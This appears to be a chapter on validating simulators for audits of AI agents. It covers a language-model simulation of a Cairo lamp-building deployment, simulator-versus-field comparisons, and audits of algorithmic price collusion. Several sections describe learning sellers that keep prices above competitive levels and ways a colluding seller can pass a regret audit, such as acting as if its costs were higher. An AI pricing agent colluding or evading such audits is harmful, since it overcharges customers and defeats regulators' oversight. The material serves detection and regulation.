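Ahmed and Khalil divide a simulator's errors into three kinds, each of which calls for a different check.

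| Error | Example with two sellers | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias: the simulator departs from the facts it was given | The data include a delivery fee, but simulated customers never pay it | Audit simulated runs against those facts |
| Estimation error: the facts rest on too few observations | The auditor estimates how often the rival runs out of stock from five weeks of data | Compare simulated and recorded rates, with margins of error |
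| Lack of coverage: nobody observed the situation | Neither seller ever charged 1.60 | Count how often the rerun leaves the record; only new observations can measure the error itself |

Estimation error falls slowly with more data, roughly with the square root of the number of observations. In Ahmed and Khalil's project, technicians missed a promised time in three of five cases, which is compatible with a true rate from 27 to 85 percent. Estimating the rate to within 10 points would take about 65 cases. More data wouldn't reduce bias, because the simulator would depart from the new facts too.

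### Two workers in Cairo

In October 2026, Ahmed and Khalil had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol manage two human workers in Cairo by chat. The model had five shifts and 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many USB desk lamps as it could, and it built two. Shops often lacked what the workers asked for, but the model's own decisions reduced output more. It bought one phone stand from a shop that had five, never got another, and waited a day after the first lamp worked before sending the workers out for the next batch of parts.

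Ahmed and Khalil then turned the first two shifts into a simulation, Memphis, in which another copy of GPT-6.1 Sol plays the workers, the shops and the rest of the city. They had first tried writing the city as a set of rules in code, but each audit found a case the rules didn't handle. A language model can handle unexpected actions, but it fills in missing details differently each time. In one early trial, the simulated workers couldn't find the delivery address and 14 finished lamps never arrived, while in another the workers found the address easily.

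They solved this with a facts file, which the simulating model has to follow exactly. Whatever the real workers saw, such as the stock and prices of the shops they visited, is the same in every trial. For things nobody observed, such as another shop's stock, a program draws a plausible value for each seed. A result that holds across seeds therefore doesn't depend on a single guess about the city, although all the guesses could still be wrong.

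The simulated city was also too easy. In one early version, the agent taped light strips inside tubes of card, an untested design that worked every time. So Ahmed and Khalil counted the setbacks in the real chats and told the simulating model to produce them at the same rates. But when the model chose the workers' own mistakes, all nine were trivial, such as a late report. A separate program now decides at random when a worker misreads an instruction or takes a wrong turn, and the simulating model must simulate the consequences.

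To look for bias, a Claude Opus 5.5 model read every exchange in each trial and estimated whether an error by the simulator or the grader had changed the number of lamps. Before the final round, Ahmed and Khalil set three conditions for accepting the simulator:

- No error had probably changed a trial's result.
- Every result was within one lamp of what the auditing model considered fair.
- The average discrepancy was at most half a lamp per trial, both with and without a page of advice that some agents received.

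The final round of ten trials was the first to meet them, but that was partly luck. When Claude Opus 5.5 later served as the agent in three more rounds on the unchanged simulator, one would have failed.

The audits also need checking. A reviewer went through four of them and accepted the verdict in three. Of the 19 findings in the four audits, the reviewer judged that 13 were correct and five were not errors, and disputed the effect claimed for the remaining one.

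An audit against the facts file also can't detect mistakes in the file itself. To look for these, Ahmed and Khalil compared eight rates of setbacks in the simulation with the real ones. Six were compatible, and the other two were higher in the simulation. All 44 simulated long car rides ran late, compared with four of six in Cairo, and a worker's first request for an item failed 83 percent of the time in the simulation, compared with 63 percent in the field.

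One of the six rates was compatible with the field despite an error in the simulation. Simulated technicians and shops missed 6 of 26 promised times for wiring, which is compatible with three of five in the field because five cases are too few to show a difference. But all six misses came from a shop that withdrew its offer to do the work. The technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of their promises, because the facts file made only one technician, across the city, ever late. No audit could flag this, since every simulated technician had followed the file. An auditor should therefore look at the cases behind a compatible rate, especially when the behavior she is investigating depends on them.

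In the final round, GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per trial, with four in one trial, one in another and none in the other three. This can't be compared directly with the two lamps from the real deployment, because the simulation covered only two of the five shifts and the simulated agent ran at medium reasoning effort instead of the maximum. After two shifts in Cairo, the real agent had no lamps, but it had three shifts left, while the simulated agent faced its final deadline.

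The recurring mistakes are better evidence than the totals. By Ahmed and Khalil's count, the agent turned down suitable stands, bought too few or improvised its own in 9 of 15 trials, which include two rounds on earlier versions of the simulator. In 7 of the 15, it stopped looking for a scarce part while more was within reach. Two models that classified the trials independently counted 14 such trials instead of 7. The facts file builds in some of the resemblance by making stands scarce, as they were for the real workers. But nothing in the file makes an agent refuse a stand when a worker finds one, so the refusals are evidence that the real agent's mistake wasn't a rare outcome.

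The page of advice worked like an edited history, telling the agent where to buy parts and who could wire them, and warning it about earlier managers' mistakes. With this advice, GPT-6.1 Sol delivered 9.2 lamps per trial, so missing knowledge probably explains much of its difficulty, at least in the simulated city. Claude Opus 5.5 improved less, from 2.2 to 4.6 lamps, but Ahmed and Khalil had based the advice on GPT-6.1 Sol's mistakes.

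Coverage remains the main weakness. Without the advice, 67 percent of the simulator's log entries that mentioned a business mentioned only ones that the real workers or their manager had dealt with. Ahmed and Khalil think this figure overstates coverage, because some of the facts about those businesses were guesses. Claude Opus 5.5 spent more of its time dealing with unfamiliar businesses, so its scores depend more on guesses. An auditor who replaces the original agent with a related model faces the same problem, because the substitute enters parts of the simulation that nobody has checked.

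Ahmed and Khalil have no evidence that scores in Memphis predict how well an agent would do with real workers, since they made only one real attempt. Testing this requires running many cases in both the simulator and the field.

### Lights that passed in simulation

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, made such a comparison for software that controls a home. They ran the same commands in a simulator and on real lights, with a camera watching the lights. The simulator passed all 240 light trials. Whether the real lights passed depended on what the researchers counted as success:

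| What counts as success | Real failures among the 240 |
|---|---|
| The job is done when the command returns | 240 |
| The software reports the new state after a set delay | 20 |
| The camera sees the change after the delay | 42 |
| The light has changed once everything settles | 0 |

The 42 failures the camera recorded each lasted less than a second. They occurred when the software switched a light off, checked a moment later, and found it still on. The simulator correctly predicted each light's final state but not how the light reached it.

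Timing could matter just as much to an auditor. Suppose a marketplace takes ten minutes to display a new price, but her simulator displays it at once. The simulator could match the daily average prices perfectly and still get the order of events wrong, including whether one seller could have seen the other's price cut before making its own. She has to validate the simulator separately for each question she wants to answer.

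Zhan and colleagues also tested whether they could predict new failures from past ones. They calculated failure rates from early trials, fixed their predictions, and then tested them on a door sensor that switched on a lamp, a combination they hadn't measured on physical devices. In the larger of two sets of sessions, the predictions had an average squared error of 0.088, compared with 0.317 for trusting a pass from the software. A table of delays measured on each device had a lower error, 0.034, but it did not do better than the predictions in the smaller set, where the lighting varied naturally. An auditor with a few matched cases should therefore start by recording where her simulator has been wrong.

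Running a second simulator was a poor substitute for field measurements. Zhan and colleagues compared two simulators on 160 cases with known physical outcomes. The second could not evaluate the 40 cases with the shortest delay because its clock was too coarse. On the other 120, the two simulators gave the same results, and both missed the same 21 failures that the camera had recorded. Requiring a case to pass in both simulators lowered the apparent failure rate from 18.75 to 17.5 percent, but only because it removed the 40 short-delay cases.

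This also weakens one argument for Memphis. Ahmed and Khalil point out that their agent failed in similar ways in their earlier rule-based simulator, which makes it less likely that a quirk of one program caused the failures. But the same people built both simulators from the same attempt, using language models from the same company.

Field measurements can also be incomplete. Zhan and colleagues used a camera's evidence only after confirming that the camera could distinguish a light that was on from one that was off, and they discarded sessions in which daylight made this impossible. At two other sites, the cameras couldn't time changes of less than a second, so the researchers recorded no verdict for those cases. An auditor should likewise record no verdict where her data has gaps. If nobody logged the rival's stock on a certain day, she shouldn't count the simulator as matching the field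 on that day, even if nothing contradicts it.

### Matching the statistics of a market

In financial markets, researchers usually can't compare a simulator with the field trader by trader, because public data don't identify who placed each order. They compare statistics instead. *Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019) lists dozens of regularities, called stylized facts, that recur across many markets. For example, price changes over periods longer than about 20 minutes barely predict later ones. Very large changes are more common than they would be under a bell curve, and turbulent periods cluster. Stock trading is heaviest near the market's open and close.

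Vyetrenko and colleagues checked two simulated markets against this list. One contained 100 "zero-intelligence" traders, which act on a rough estimate of a stock's value and ignore the other orders in the market. The other mixed 50 of these with traders that followed price trends, learned from recent orders or offered to both buy and sell. Both markets produced the large price changes, and the mixed one was generally closer to real data. Neither reproduced the lack of correlation between successive price changes. In the mixed market, trading was lightest at the open and close, when real trading is heaviest.

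A failure like this shows researchers what to repair, but a success is harder to interpret. Earlier work had shown that traders placing orders at random can reproduce realistic price movements, so some regularities probably come from the exchange's rules rather than anyone's strategy. A simulator can match these regularities even if its traders behave nothing like real ones.

Many of these tests also leave out the agent under investigation. The simulator runs by itself, and researchers compare its statistics with those of a real market. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) calls this "realism in isolation" and treats a match as a prerequisite for realism. An auditor also needs to know how the simulated market responds when her agent places an order.

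A deeper problem is equifinality, which means that different mechanisms can produce the same statistics. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) lists several such mechanisms, including random traders, traders who switch between strategies, and fully rational traders exposed to suitable random shocks. Different settings of a single model can also give the same result, and *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (2022) warns that researchers then can't attribute a change in the market to any one setting. These problems are well known, but according to *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* (2019), most studies still validate their models only by showing that they reproduce a set of regularities.

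### Reconstructing the Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, American stock prices plunged and recovered within minutes. This Flash Crash is one of the most frequently simulated events in finance, and its causes are still disputed. The official report blamed a large sell order in the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 stock index. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) used records that identified traders, and concluded that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, did not trigger the crash but worsened it by how they responded to the selling. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) lists other explanations, including a vicious circle in which prices become less informative and traders become less willing to trade.

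Researchers have reproduced a flash crash with very different simulated traders. *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500* (Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues, 2012) used zero-intelligence traders that differed in how fast they placed orders and at what prices. Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues object in *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (2024) that this model reproduced only the rough shape of the crash. They fitted their own simulator to the usual statistical regularities in market data, then added a large institutional seller, which produced a realistic version of the crash.

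*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) also added a distressed seller, with orders matched to those of the real seller in the 2010 crash. Its other traders acted without strategy. The simulated crash was roughly like the real one, and prices recovered, but the long period of turbulence that followed the real crash was missing because these traders can't keep reacting to past volatility.

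*Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014) simulates a market in which crashes happen without a large seller. Slow traders follow trends or bet that an asset's price will return to its underlying value, while fast traders join in when prices move enough. The paper defines a flash crash as a fall of at least 5 percent followed by a recovery within 30 minutes. Over 50 runs of 1,200 trading sessions each, the simulation averaged 8.8 crashes per run with the fast traders and had none when they were removed.

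Yet both versions reproduced the same three standard patterns: successive price changes were uncorrelated, large changes were common, and turbulent periods clustered. An auditor who checked only these patterns could not have distinguished a market that crashes nearly nine times per run from one that never crashes. Measuring volatility would have helped, because it was four times as high with the fast traders present.

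Reproducing the 2010 crash in a model isn't enough for a regulator to determine whether it would have happened without the large sell order. A model can produce a fall and a recovery with that order as the trigger, but Jacob Leal and colleagues' model can produce them without such an order.

*Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* reports that comparing individual orders and traders, as well as overall statistics, is a partial remedy. Fewer mechanisms can match such detailed data, though several still may. Kirilenko and colleagues' records allow this comparison, but few outsiders have access to similar records.

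Another sensible response is to keep every version of the simulator that fits. *Calibrating Over-Parametrized Simulation Models* (2021) accepts all settings whose mismatch with the data is below a set limit. It tested 17 candidate versions against a simulated market whose true settings were known. The accepted versions closely matched that market's regularities, while each rejected version differed a lot on one measure or noticeably on several. An auditor can rerun her agent in all the accepted versions and see whether her conclusion changes.

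Newer simulators have the same problem. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) takes its traders' likely behavior from a language model and simulates the market 500 times. Repeating the simulation reduces the effect of chance on the results, but it can't correct a wrong description of the traders.

### Validating the simulator before using it

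An auditor should validate her simulator before she looks at what the suspected agent does in it. Otherwise she may stop improving it as soon as it gives the answer she expects. Suppose she wants to know whether one seller would have retaliated within five rounds if the other had cut its price to 1.60. She builds the simulator from the records for January to September and holds back October to December to test it. She holds back whole months rather than scattered days because a simulator can predict a missing Tuesday quite well from the Monday and Wednesday around it. Ahmed and Khalil acknowledge that their simulator may be fitted to the five seeds they used throughout development, because they held none back.

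She then predicts the held-back months one day at a time, starting each day from the recorded situation, to get a lower bound on the average one-step error in the lemma. Suppose the simulator puts the average probability of selling more than 40 units in a day at 10 percent, but sales exceed 40 on 28 of the 92 days, or 30 percent. The average one-step error is at least as large as the gap between the simulator's average probability and the true one. The observed gap is 20 points. Allowing for random variation, the true gap is at least about 11 points, so the sum in the lemma exceeds 100 percent after ten days. A small gap would be less informative, because the simulator could still be wrong about some other event.

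She should also run the simulator for several weeks without correcting it, since small daily errors can accumulate. If the simulator gives a 90 percent range for weekly sales, actual sales should fall inside it in about nine weeks out of ten. She can also compare the simulator with a simple forecast that each day will be like the one before. That forecast will be very accurate in a market with steady prices, so if the simulator does no better, its accuracy isn't evidence that it captures how customers or rivals respond.

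Real shocks are the most relevant test because the auditor's forced price cut is itself a shock. She can look for a supplier's price rise, a week in which the rival ran out of stock, or a genuine discount, and keep at least one of these out of the data used to build the simulator. She then feeds in the outside event at the time it happened and lets the simulated market respond. Byrd and colleagues designed ABIDES to do something similar for stock markets by simulating a particular historical date and introducing real information when it arrived. She should compare the simulated and real responses in size and duration as well as direction. The 2018 reconstruction of the Flash Crash got the direction right but not the duration.

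A change in market rules can also test a simulator. Vyetrenko and colleagues describe simulations by Nasdaq's researchers in which allowing smaller price steps sometimes widened the gap between buying and selling prices, contrary to what one would expect. If a surprising forecast like this proves correct in the real market, it is better evidence that the simulator is realistic than another matched statistic would be.

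Before opening the held-back records, the auditor has to decide how large a mismatch will make her abandon the rerun. She should base that limit on how large an error could change her answer. In the standard experiment, cutting the price from 1.775 to 1.60 raises a seller's profit for that round by about a tenth. If real customers bought 9 percent less at the lower price than the simulator predicts, that gain would vanish, and the seller would have no temptation to undercut that a punishment could deter. She might therefore decide to abandon any calculation of whether undercutting pays if the simulator's sales forecasts after real price cuts are off by more than 4 percent on average.

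That limit may not rule out every use of the simulator. If a frozen seller sees only past prices, its reaction to a price cut doesn't depend on how many customers buy, so the auditor could still test whether it retaliates. If the seller also tracks its sales, the same forecasting error could change its reaction, and the auditor would have to abandon that test as well.

If the record contains no price cut like the one she plans to force, these checks don't test the most important part of the simulator, its response to that cut. As with fitted rivals, she can then report only what holds in every version that fits the record, and she should say that the response to the cut depends on untested assumptions. If she repairs the simulator after it fails, she needs months other than October to December to test the repair, because she has now used those months to build it.

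## Testing field data without a rerun

If the simulator fails its validation, or no copy of the agent remains, the auditor still has the field data. These normally show only what the agent did. But if the agent chose some of its actions at random and logged the probability of each, the auditor can estimate what other actions would have earned, because the random choices were in effect small experiments on the real market.

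### Learning from recorded randomness

Off-policy evaluation uses data from one policy to estimate how well another would have done. The simplest method, inverse-propensity weighting, divides each recorded outcome by the probability that the agent would choose the action it took. Rare actions then count for more, which makes up for how seldom they occur.

Suppose a seller posts a high price 90 percent of the time, for a profit of 0.30, and a low price 10 percent of the time, for 0.42. It averages 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.312 per round. To estimate what it would have earned by always posting the low price, the auditor takes 1,000 rounds, divides the profit in each of the 100 low-price rounds by 0.10, counts the other rounds as zero, and averages:

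(100 × 0.42 / 0.10) / 1,000 = 0.42

Switching to the low price would have gained 0.42 − 0.312 = 0.108 per round.

A plain average of the 100 low-price rounds would give the same answer here, but only because the odds never changed. Suppose instead that half the rounds are busy. The seller posts the low price in 18 percent of busy rounds, earning 0.50, and in 2 percent of quiet rounds, earning 0.34. Ninety of the 100 low prices now fall in busy rounds, so the plain average is 0.484. Dividing each profit by its own probability gives the right answer:

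(90 × 0.50 / 0.18 + 10 × 0.34 / 0.02) / 1,000 = 0.42

The estimate still varies by chance. In 1,000 rounds, a 10 percent chance could easily produce 81 low prices or 119, and the first calculation would then give 0.34 or 0.50. With 10,000 rounds, the range narrows to about 0.40 to 0.44. The auditor has no data to weight for a price the seller never charged, so if the seller charged 1.775 all year, the auditor can't produce an estimate for any other price.

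The method is unreliable for strategies that last many rounds. To evaluate a 20-round plan, the auditor needs stretches of the record in which the seller's actions match the plan. The weight on such a stretch is a product of 20 ratios, each the plan's probability of an action divided by the seller's. If the plan always picks a price that the seller charged half the time, each ratio is 2 and the weight is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. A year of 15-minute rounds contains about 1,750 separate stretches of 20 rounds, so the chance that any of them matches the plan is about 1 in 600. The auditor would almost always get an estimate of zero. If she found a match, her estimate would be about 600 times the profit the seller earned in that stretch.

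She can avoid such weights by evaluating one round at a time, but a one-round estimate, like log replay, leaves out how rivals would later have reacted. The seller earned the profit of 0.42 in occasional low-price rounds, against a rival that mostly faced high prices. If the seller had charged the low price in every round, the rival might have matched it, and profit might have fallen below 0.30.

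An auditor can still use recorded randomness in the seller's prices to see how a rival's reaction begins. If the odds of a low price were the same in every round, chance alone decided which rounds had one, so the auditor can compare the rival's behavior after low and high prices. Suppose the rival cut its own price after 60 of 100 low prices but only 90 of 900 high ones. The low price then made a cut more likely by 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. This is a field version of forcing a price cut in a simulation. It measures the response to a one-round change, after which the seller returned to its usual policy, so it doesn't show how the rival would respond to a lasting cut.

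### The calibrated-regret audit

Hartline and colleagues built an audit on one-round estimates. They consider a seller non-collusive if its prices come close to a best response to the market it faces, taking its rivals' prices as given. Calibrated regret measures how far it falls short. For each price the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned the most on average in those rounds, and then adds up the gains:

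calibrated regret = sum over all prices used of (share of rounds at that price × average gain from the best replacement)

In the two-price example, replacing the high price with the low one gains 0.12 per round in 90 percent of rounds, and replacing the low price gains nothing. The regret is therefore 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.108.

A weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's earnings with what the best single price would have earned throughout. Hartline and colleagues show that a colluding seller with private information can have no regret by this measure. In their example, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and buyers value each product at anything from 0 to 1. Competitive prices would be about 0.50 and 0.55, but the higher-cost seller charges 0.66. The lower-cost seller can tell when a buyer values both products at 0.5 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else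 0.66, earning about 0.178 per buyer. The best single price would earn it slightly less, 0.177, so it has no best-in-hindsight regret. But it would earn about 0.013 more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, so its calibrated regret is positive.

The audit deliberately ignores how rivals would later react to a price change. A seller that keeps its price high because a cut would start a price war may be maximizing its long-run profit. That would count in the seller's favor under policy regret, a measure that lets rivals respond to the change, but Hartline and colleagues regard the result as collusion. In the standard pricing experiment, a seller at 1.775 could gain about 0.031 in a round by charging 1.60. That gain counts as regret whether the seller keeps its price high to avoid punishment or because it has never discovered that undercutting is profitable, so the audit can't separate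 genuine from spurious collusion.

For each round, the auditor needs the price, the quantity sold and the probability with which the seller would have charged each possible price. She doesn't need the source code, because she is judging only the prices. She doesn't need a simulator or even the rivals' prices, because rivals and customers affect the seller's profit in a round only through how much it would sell at each price, and she can estimate those quantities from the seller's own random price changes. Hartline's review, *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), adds that this approach protects firms' intellectual property. Any seller can pass the audit whatever its rivals do. If all of them pass, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, a broader version of Nash equilibrium in which sellers may respond to shared information, as when hotels all charge more on weekdays.

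The auditor may not know the seller's costs, so she calculates the regret for every cost in a plausible range and uses the lowest. Suppose the seller sells 0.5 units per round at the high price of 1.60 and 1 unit at the low price of 1.42. With a cost of 1, the profits are 0.30 and 0.42, as before. With a cost of 1.24, both prices earn 0.18 and the regret is zero, so the seller passes if 1.24 is a plausible cost. If the auditor can show that the cost is at most 1.10, the profits at that cost are 0.25 and 0.32, and the lowest possible regret is 0.9 × 0.07 = 0.063.

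To pass, the estimated regret plus an error margin must be no more than twice a target level. The margin grows when the seller rarely tries some of its prices, so a colluding seller can't pass by supplying uninformative data. Hartline and colleagues prove that the following number of rounds is enough:

2 × ln(2k² / α) × (k × highest price / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here k is the number of prices, α the accepted chance of error, r the target regret and π the lowest probability with which the seller uses any price. For the two-price seller, with a target of 0.05 and a 5 percent chance of error, the formula gives about 5 million rounds, or over 140 years at 15 minutes per round. With 15 prices, each used at least 1 percent of the time, it gives about 43 billion rounds. These numbers come from a guarantee that holds however the market changes. An auditor with one year of data from a slow market can't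 claim that guarantee, though a smaller sample could still be informative.

### Prices the seller never tried

The original audit requires the seller to give every price some chance of being chosen in every round. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, point out that honest sellers may have reasons not to. For example, a shop may prefer 2.99 to 3.00, or know from experience that some prices will do badly.

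Their refinement uses pessimistic regret, the highest regret compatible with the data. They assume only that a higher price never sells more. If the seller never tried a price, the auditor supposes that it would have sold as much as the next lower price the seller did try. If the seller tried no lower price, she supposes that every customer would have bought. In the two-price example, she would credit an untried price of 1.50 with the 1 unit sold at 1.42. That makes its profit 0.50, and the regret rises from 0.108 to

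0.9 × (0.50 − 0.30) + 0.1 × (0.50 − 0.42) = 0.188

The true figure may be much lower, but the seller has to show that. Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit can be more lenient and still reliably fail sellers with persistent regret. Under the refinement, a seller doesn't have to try every price but still has to experiment. A seller that charged 1.775 all year still fails, because the auditor has to assume that a slightly lower price would have won every customer.

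The refined audit can also work without logged probabilities if the seller's policy changes slowly. The auditor then estimates these probabilities from how often the seller used each price over a stretch of rounds. Hartline and colleagues have no test for whether a policy changes slowly enough, so the auditor would have to establish this from what she knows about the software.

The result applies only to the run that produced the data. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller that flips a coin to decide whether to use a collusive algorithm or a competitive one. A seller that ends up using the competitive one passes the audit, even if the auditor knows about the coin. They prove that observable data isn't enough to judge the algorithm itself, so a regulator who wants to know how often a design produces colluding sellers still has to retrain it.

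### How a colluding seller can pass

A seller can pass the audit by acting, even unintentionally, as if its costs were higher than they are. Hartline and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each a million rounds long, of two Q-learning sellers without memory, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The cheaper seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, it would fail the audit if the auditor knew its cost but pass if she thought a cost of 0.3 was plausible, even though its algorithm used the true cost throughout.

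The 2024 paper acknowledges that this problem is old, since people who collude can also pretend to have high costs. The 2025 paper suggests investigating what costs are reasonable in the particular market, or requiring vendors' software to log the cost each customer enters. Logging seems the better protection where a regulator can impose it, because the auditor can then check a single number against invoices.

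The need for randomized, logged choices is a bigger obstacle in an investigation of past conduct. Hartline and colleagues propose the audit as a rule that sellers know about in advance. They show that a seller can adapt any good algorithm by charging random prices in a small share of rounds. If that share is 1 percent and the highest price is 1, regret rises by at most 0.01. It's fair to fail a seller that didn't keep the data if such a rule was in place, but otherwise a failure for lack of data isn't evidence of collusion.

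A seller can also fail the test because its software is poor at finding profitable prices. Hartline and colleagues reply that good algorithms are readily available, so a firm has no business reason to use a bad one. That may justify a rule against bad software, but it doesn't make using such software evidence that a particular seller colluded.

### High prices without threats

A seller can pass the audit in a market where customers pay far too much. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers with no costs. In its simplest market, the cheaper seller gets every customer and the monopoly price is 1. One seller deploys a learning algorithm with low regret. The other then looks for the strategy that earns it the most against that algorithm, and drawing its prices at random from a fixed distribution is enough to keep prices high.

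For instance, in 37 percent of rounds the second seller could charge 1, and in the rest it could draw a lower price at random, never below 0.37. It can set the odds so that undercutting wins the learner just enough extra sales to make up for the lower price. A slight tilt in those odds then leads the learner to settle just below 1. Each seller earns about 0.37 per round, and customers pay about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues report numerical evidence that prices can reach at least this level, though the minimum they prove is lower. Neither seller threatens the other, and the random draw ignores the learner's prices, so an auditor who forced the learner to cut its price in a rerun would see no retaliation.

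They conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include cases without threats. Hartline (2026) replies in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* that collusion takes at least two willing parties and that only the seller with the lottery is pricing non-competitively. That seller would fail the audit, because it earns 0.37 per round but could earn nearly 1 by always charging slightly less than the learner. Both sides agree that prices are competitive if every seller has low calibrated regret, so much of the dispute is over the word "collusion." An auditor should therefore test every seller in the market, since the learner would pass if tested alone. Hartline concedes that a regulator may struggle to tell a manipulator from a seller that prices badly, and that regulating both may be difficult.

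Some lawmakers have tried to restrict what algorithms may learn from one another instead of auditing their prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, criticize recent laws in California and New York, and federal proposals, for trying to suppress implicit communication between algorithms. They prove that when a seller with low calibrated regret plays against a broad class of other learners, the pattern of play in some games inevitably contains information worth acting on. Banning all such information would therefore also ban algorithms that compete well. The proof relies on specially constructed games, so it doesn't show how much information passes between sellers in an ordinary market.

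### Did the firms agree to use the same software?

Competitors often buy their pricing software from the same vendor. Plaintiffs in the United States have sued the vendors RealPage and Yardi over apartment rents, and have sued hotels that used Rainmaker's software over room prices. The legal question in such cases is whether the firms agreed to adopt the software together. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington, 2024) offers a way to answer it by comparing prices across markets or over time.

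His argument starts from the premise that the vendor wants to make the software worth as much as possible to its buyers. If each firm decides independently whether to adopt, the software is worth the difference between the firm's profit with it and its profit without it, while other firms keep using it. Designing the software to charge above the competitive level raises a firm's profit with it, but raises the profit the firm could make without it by more, because a firm without it can undercut the others. That makes the software worth less, so the vendor keeps average prices at the competitive level and makes its money by helping firms respond to changes in demand. If the firms have agreed that either all of them adopt or none do, no firm plans to stay out and undercut the others, so the vendor does best by maximizing the adopters' joint profit, as a cartel manager would.

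In Harrington's model, prices depend on whether firms adopt the software independently or coordinate their adoption. Suppose a firm's average demand is 1 minus its own price plus half its rivals' average price, and costs are zero. With independent adoption, the average price is 0.67 however many firms use the software. With coordinated adoption, the adopters' average price is 0.78 when half the firms adopt and 1.00 when all do. Firms outside the agreement also raise their prices, to 0.68 when half adopt.

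Harrington considers three possible signs of an agreement: adopters' prices rise with the share of firms that adopt, non-adopters' prices rise with that share, or adopters charge more than non-adopters. He recommends looking for the first, because non-adopters may take time to learn that they can charge more, and adopters may have lower costs, which would hide the price difference between the two groups.

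The auditor needs to know which firms adopted the software, what they charged, and what else could have affected their prices. She also needs markets or periods with different shares of adopters. A two-firm market provides no such variation, because an agreement there has to include both firms. The result can mislead her if the firms' reasons for adopting also affect their prices. For example, if high-cost firms adopt first, adopters' average price may fall as more firms adopt, even if all the adopters have agreed to collude.

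Harrington offers the test as circumstantial evidence to use alongside other evidence. The test doesn't examine how the software keeps prices high. In his model the vendor chooses a pricing rule, so the model doesn't cover algorithms that learn to collude after firms have adopted them independently. Prices set by such algorithms could also rise with the adoption share, so a positive result is weaker evidence of an agreement when the software learns from live sales.

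### German fuel stations

The best-known field study of pricing algorithms uses a similar comparison. German fuel stations must report every price change to a public agency in real time, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices. Two of the researchers summarize the design and main numbers in a piece with the same title (Clark and Ershov, 2023).

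Nobody outside the industry knew which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from how each station set its prices. They looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, how strongly it responded to oil prices, and how strongly it responded to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if its sharpest changes in at least two of the four measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified, mostly in the summer of 2017.

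Simply comparing adopters with other stations would be unreliable, because a better manager might both buy the software and earn higher margins. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether each station would. This assumes that a brand's headquarters makes adoption cheaper for all its stations, whatever their local circumstances. The method fails if a brand changed something else about its pricing at the same time.

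Adoption raised margins by about 15 percent, but not at stations without local competitors. If the software only forecast demand better, it should have helped monopolists too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40 percent compared with markets where none did, but the figure is 30 percent in the announcement of a 2024 talk by Ershov (MSI, 2024).

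The estimates depend on how the researchers identify adopters. In their 2021 working paper of the same name, Assad, Clark and colleagues used three markers and data from January 2016 to December 2018. They counted about 30 percent of stations as adopters and estimated that margins rose by 9 percent on average, and by 38 percent in two-station markets where both stations adopted. The central pattern was the same in both versions and is more convincing than any single percentage.

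The study also gives some evidence of how the margins rose. In markets where every station had adopted, a station became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut with a cut of its own, but its response to price increases didn't change. The method could account for part of this, since a faster response to competitors was one of the signs used to identify adoption, but it doesn't explain why only the response to cuts changed. The Q-learning sellers of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, by contrast, mostly reacted to price rises in the same way as to cuts. According to the 2021 paper, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted, which would fit algorithms that needed time to learn.

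Assad and colleagues interpret this as algorithms learning to collude without an agreement. Harrington cites the same study as proof that his test for an agreement can work in practice, since adopters' prices were higher where more firms had adopted. Comparing markets can't show which explanation is right. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any company they mention. They also couldn't observe whether competing stations used the same software, and they recommend that authorities take a census to find out.

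### Combining field data with a rerun

| Method | What the auditor needs | What she can learn | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated-regret audit | Each seller's prices, sales and logged odds, and a range of costs | Whether each seller priced close to a best response | Whether threats, poor learning or something else kept prices high |
| Comparison by adoption | Prices from many markets or periods, and who adopted | Whether prices rise as more competitors use the software | Whether a particular pair colluded, and how |
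| Rerun | The agents, their histories and, for profits, a valid simulator | How the agents respond to situations that never arose | Anything that depends on untested parts of the simulation |

A regulator watching hundreds of markets would sensibly start with the comparison by adoption, which needs no cooperation from the firms if prices are public and she can infer who adopted. In Germany, this would have led her to the small markets where every station had adopted. She could then demand sales records and logged odds from those stations and calculate their regret. If every station has low regret at its true cost, prices are competitive and she has little reason to pay for a rerun. If regret is high, she needs to rerun the agents to find out whether retaliation is the cause.

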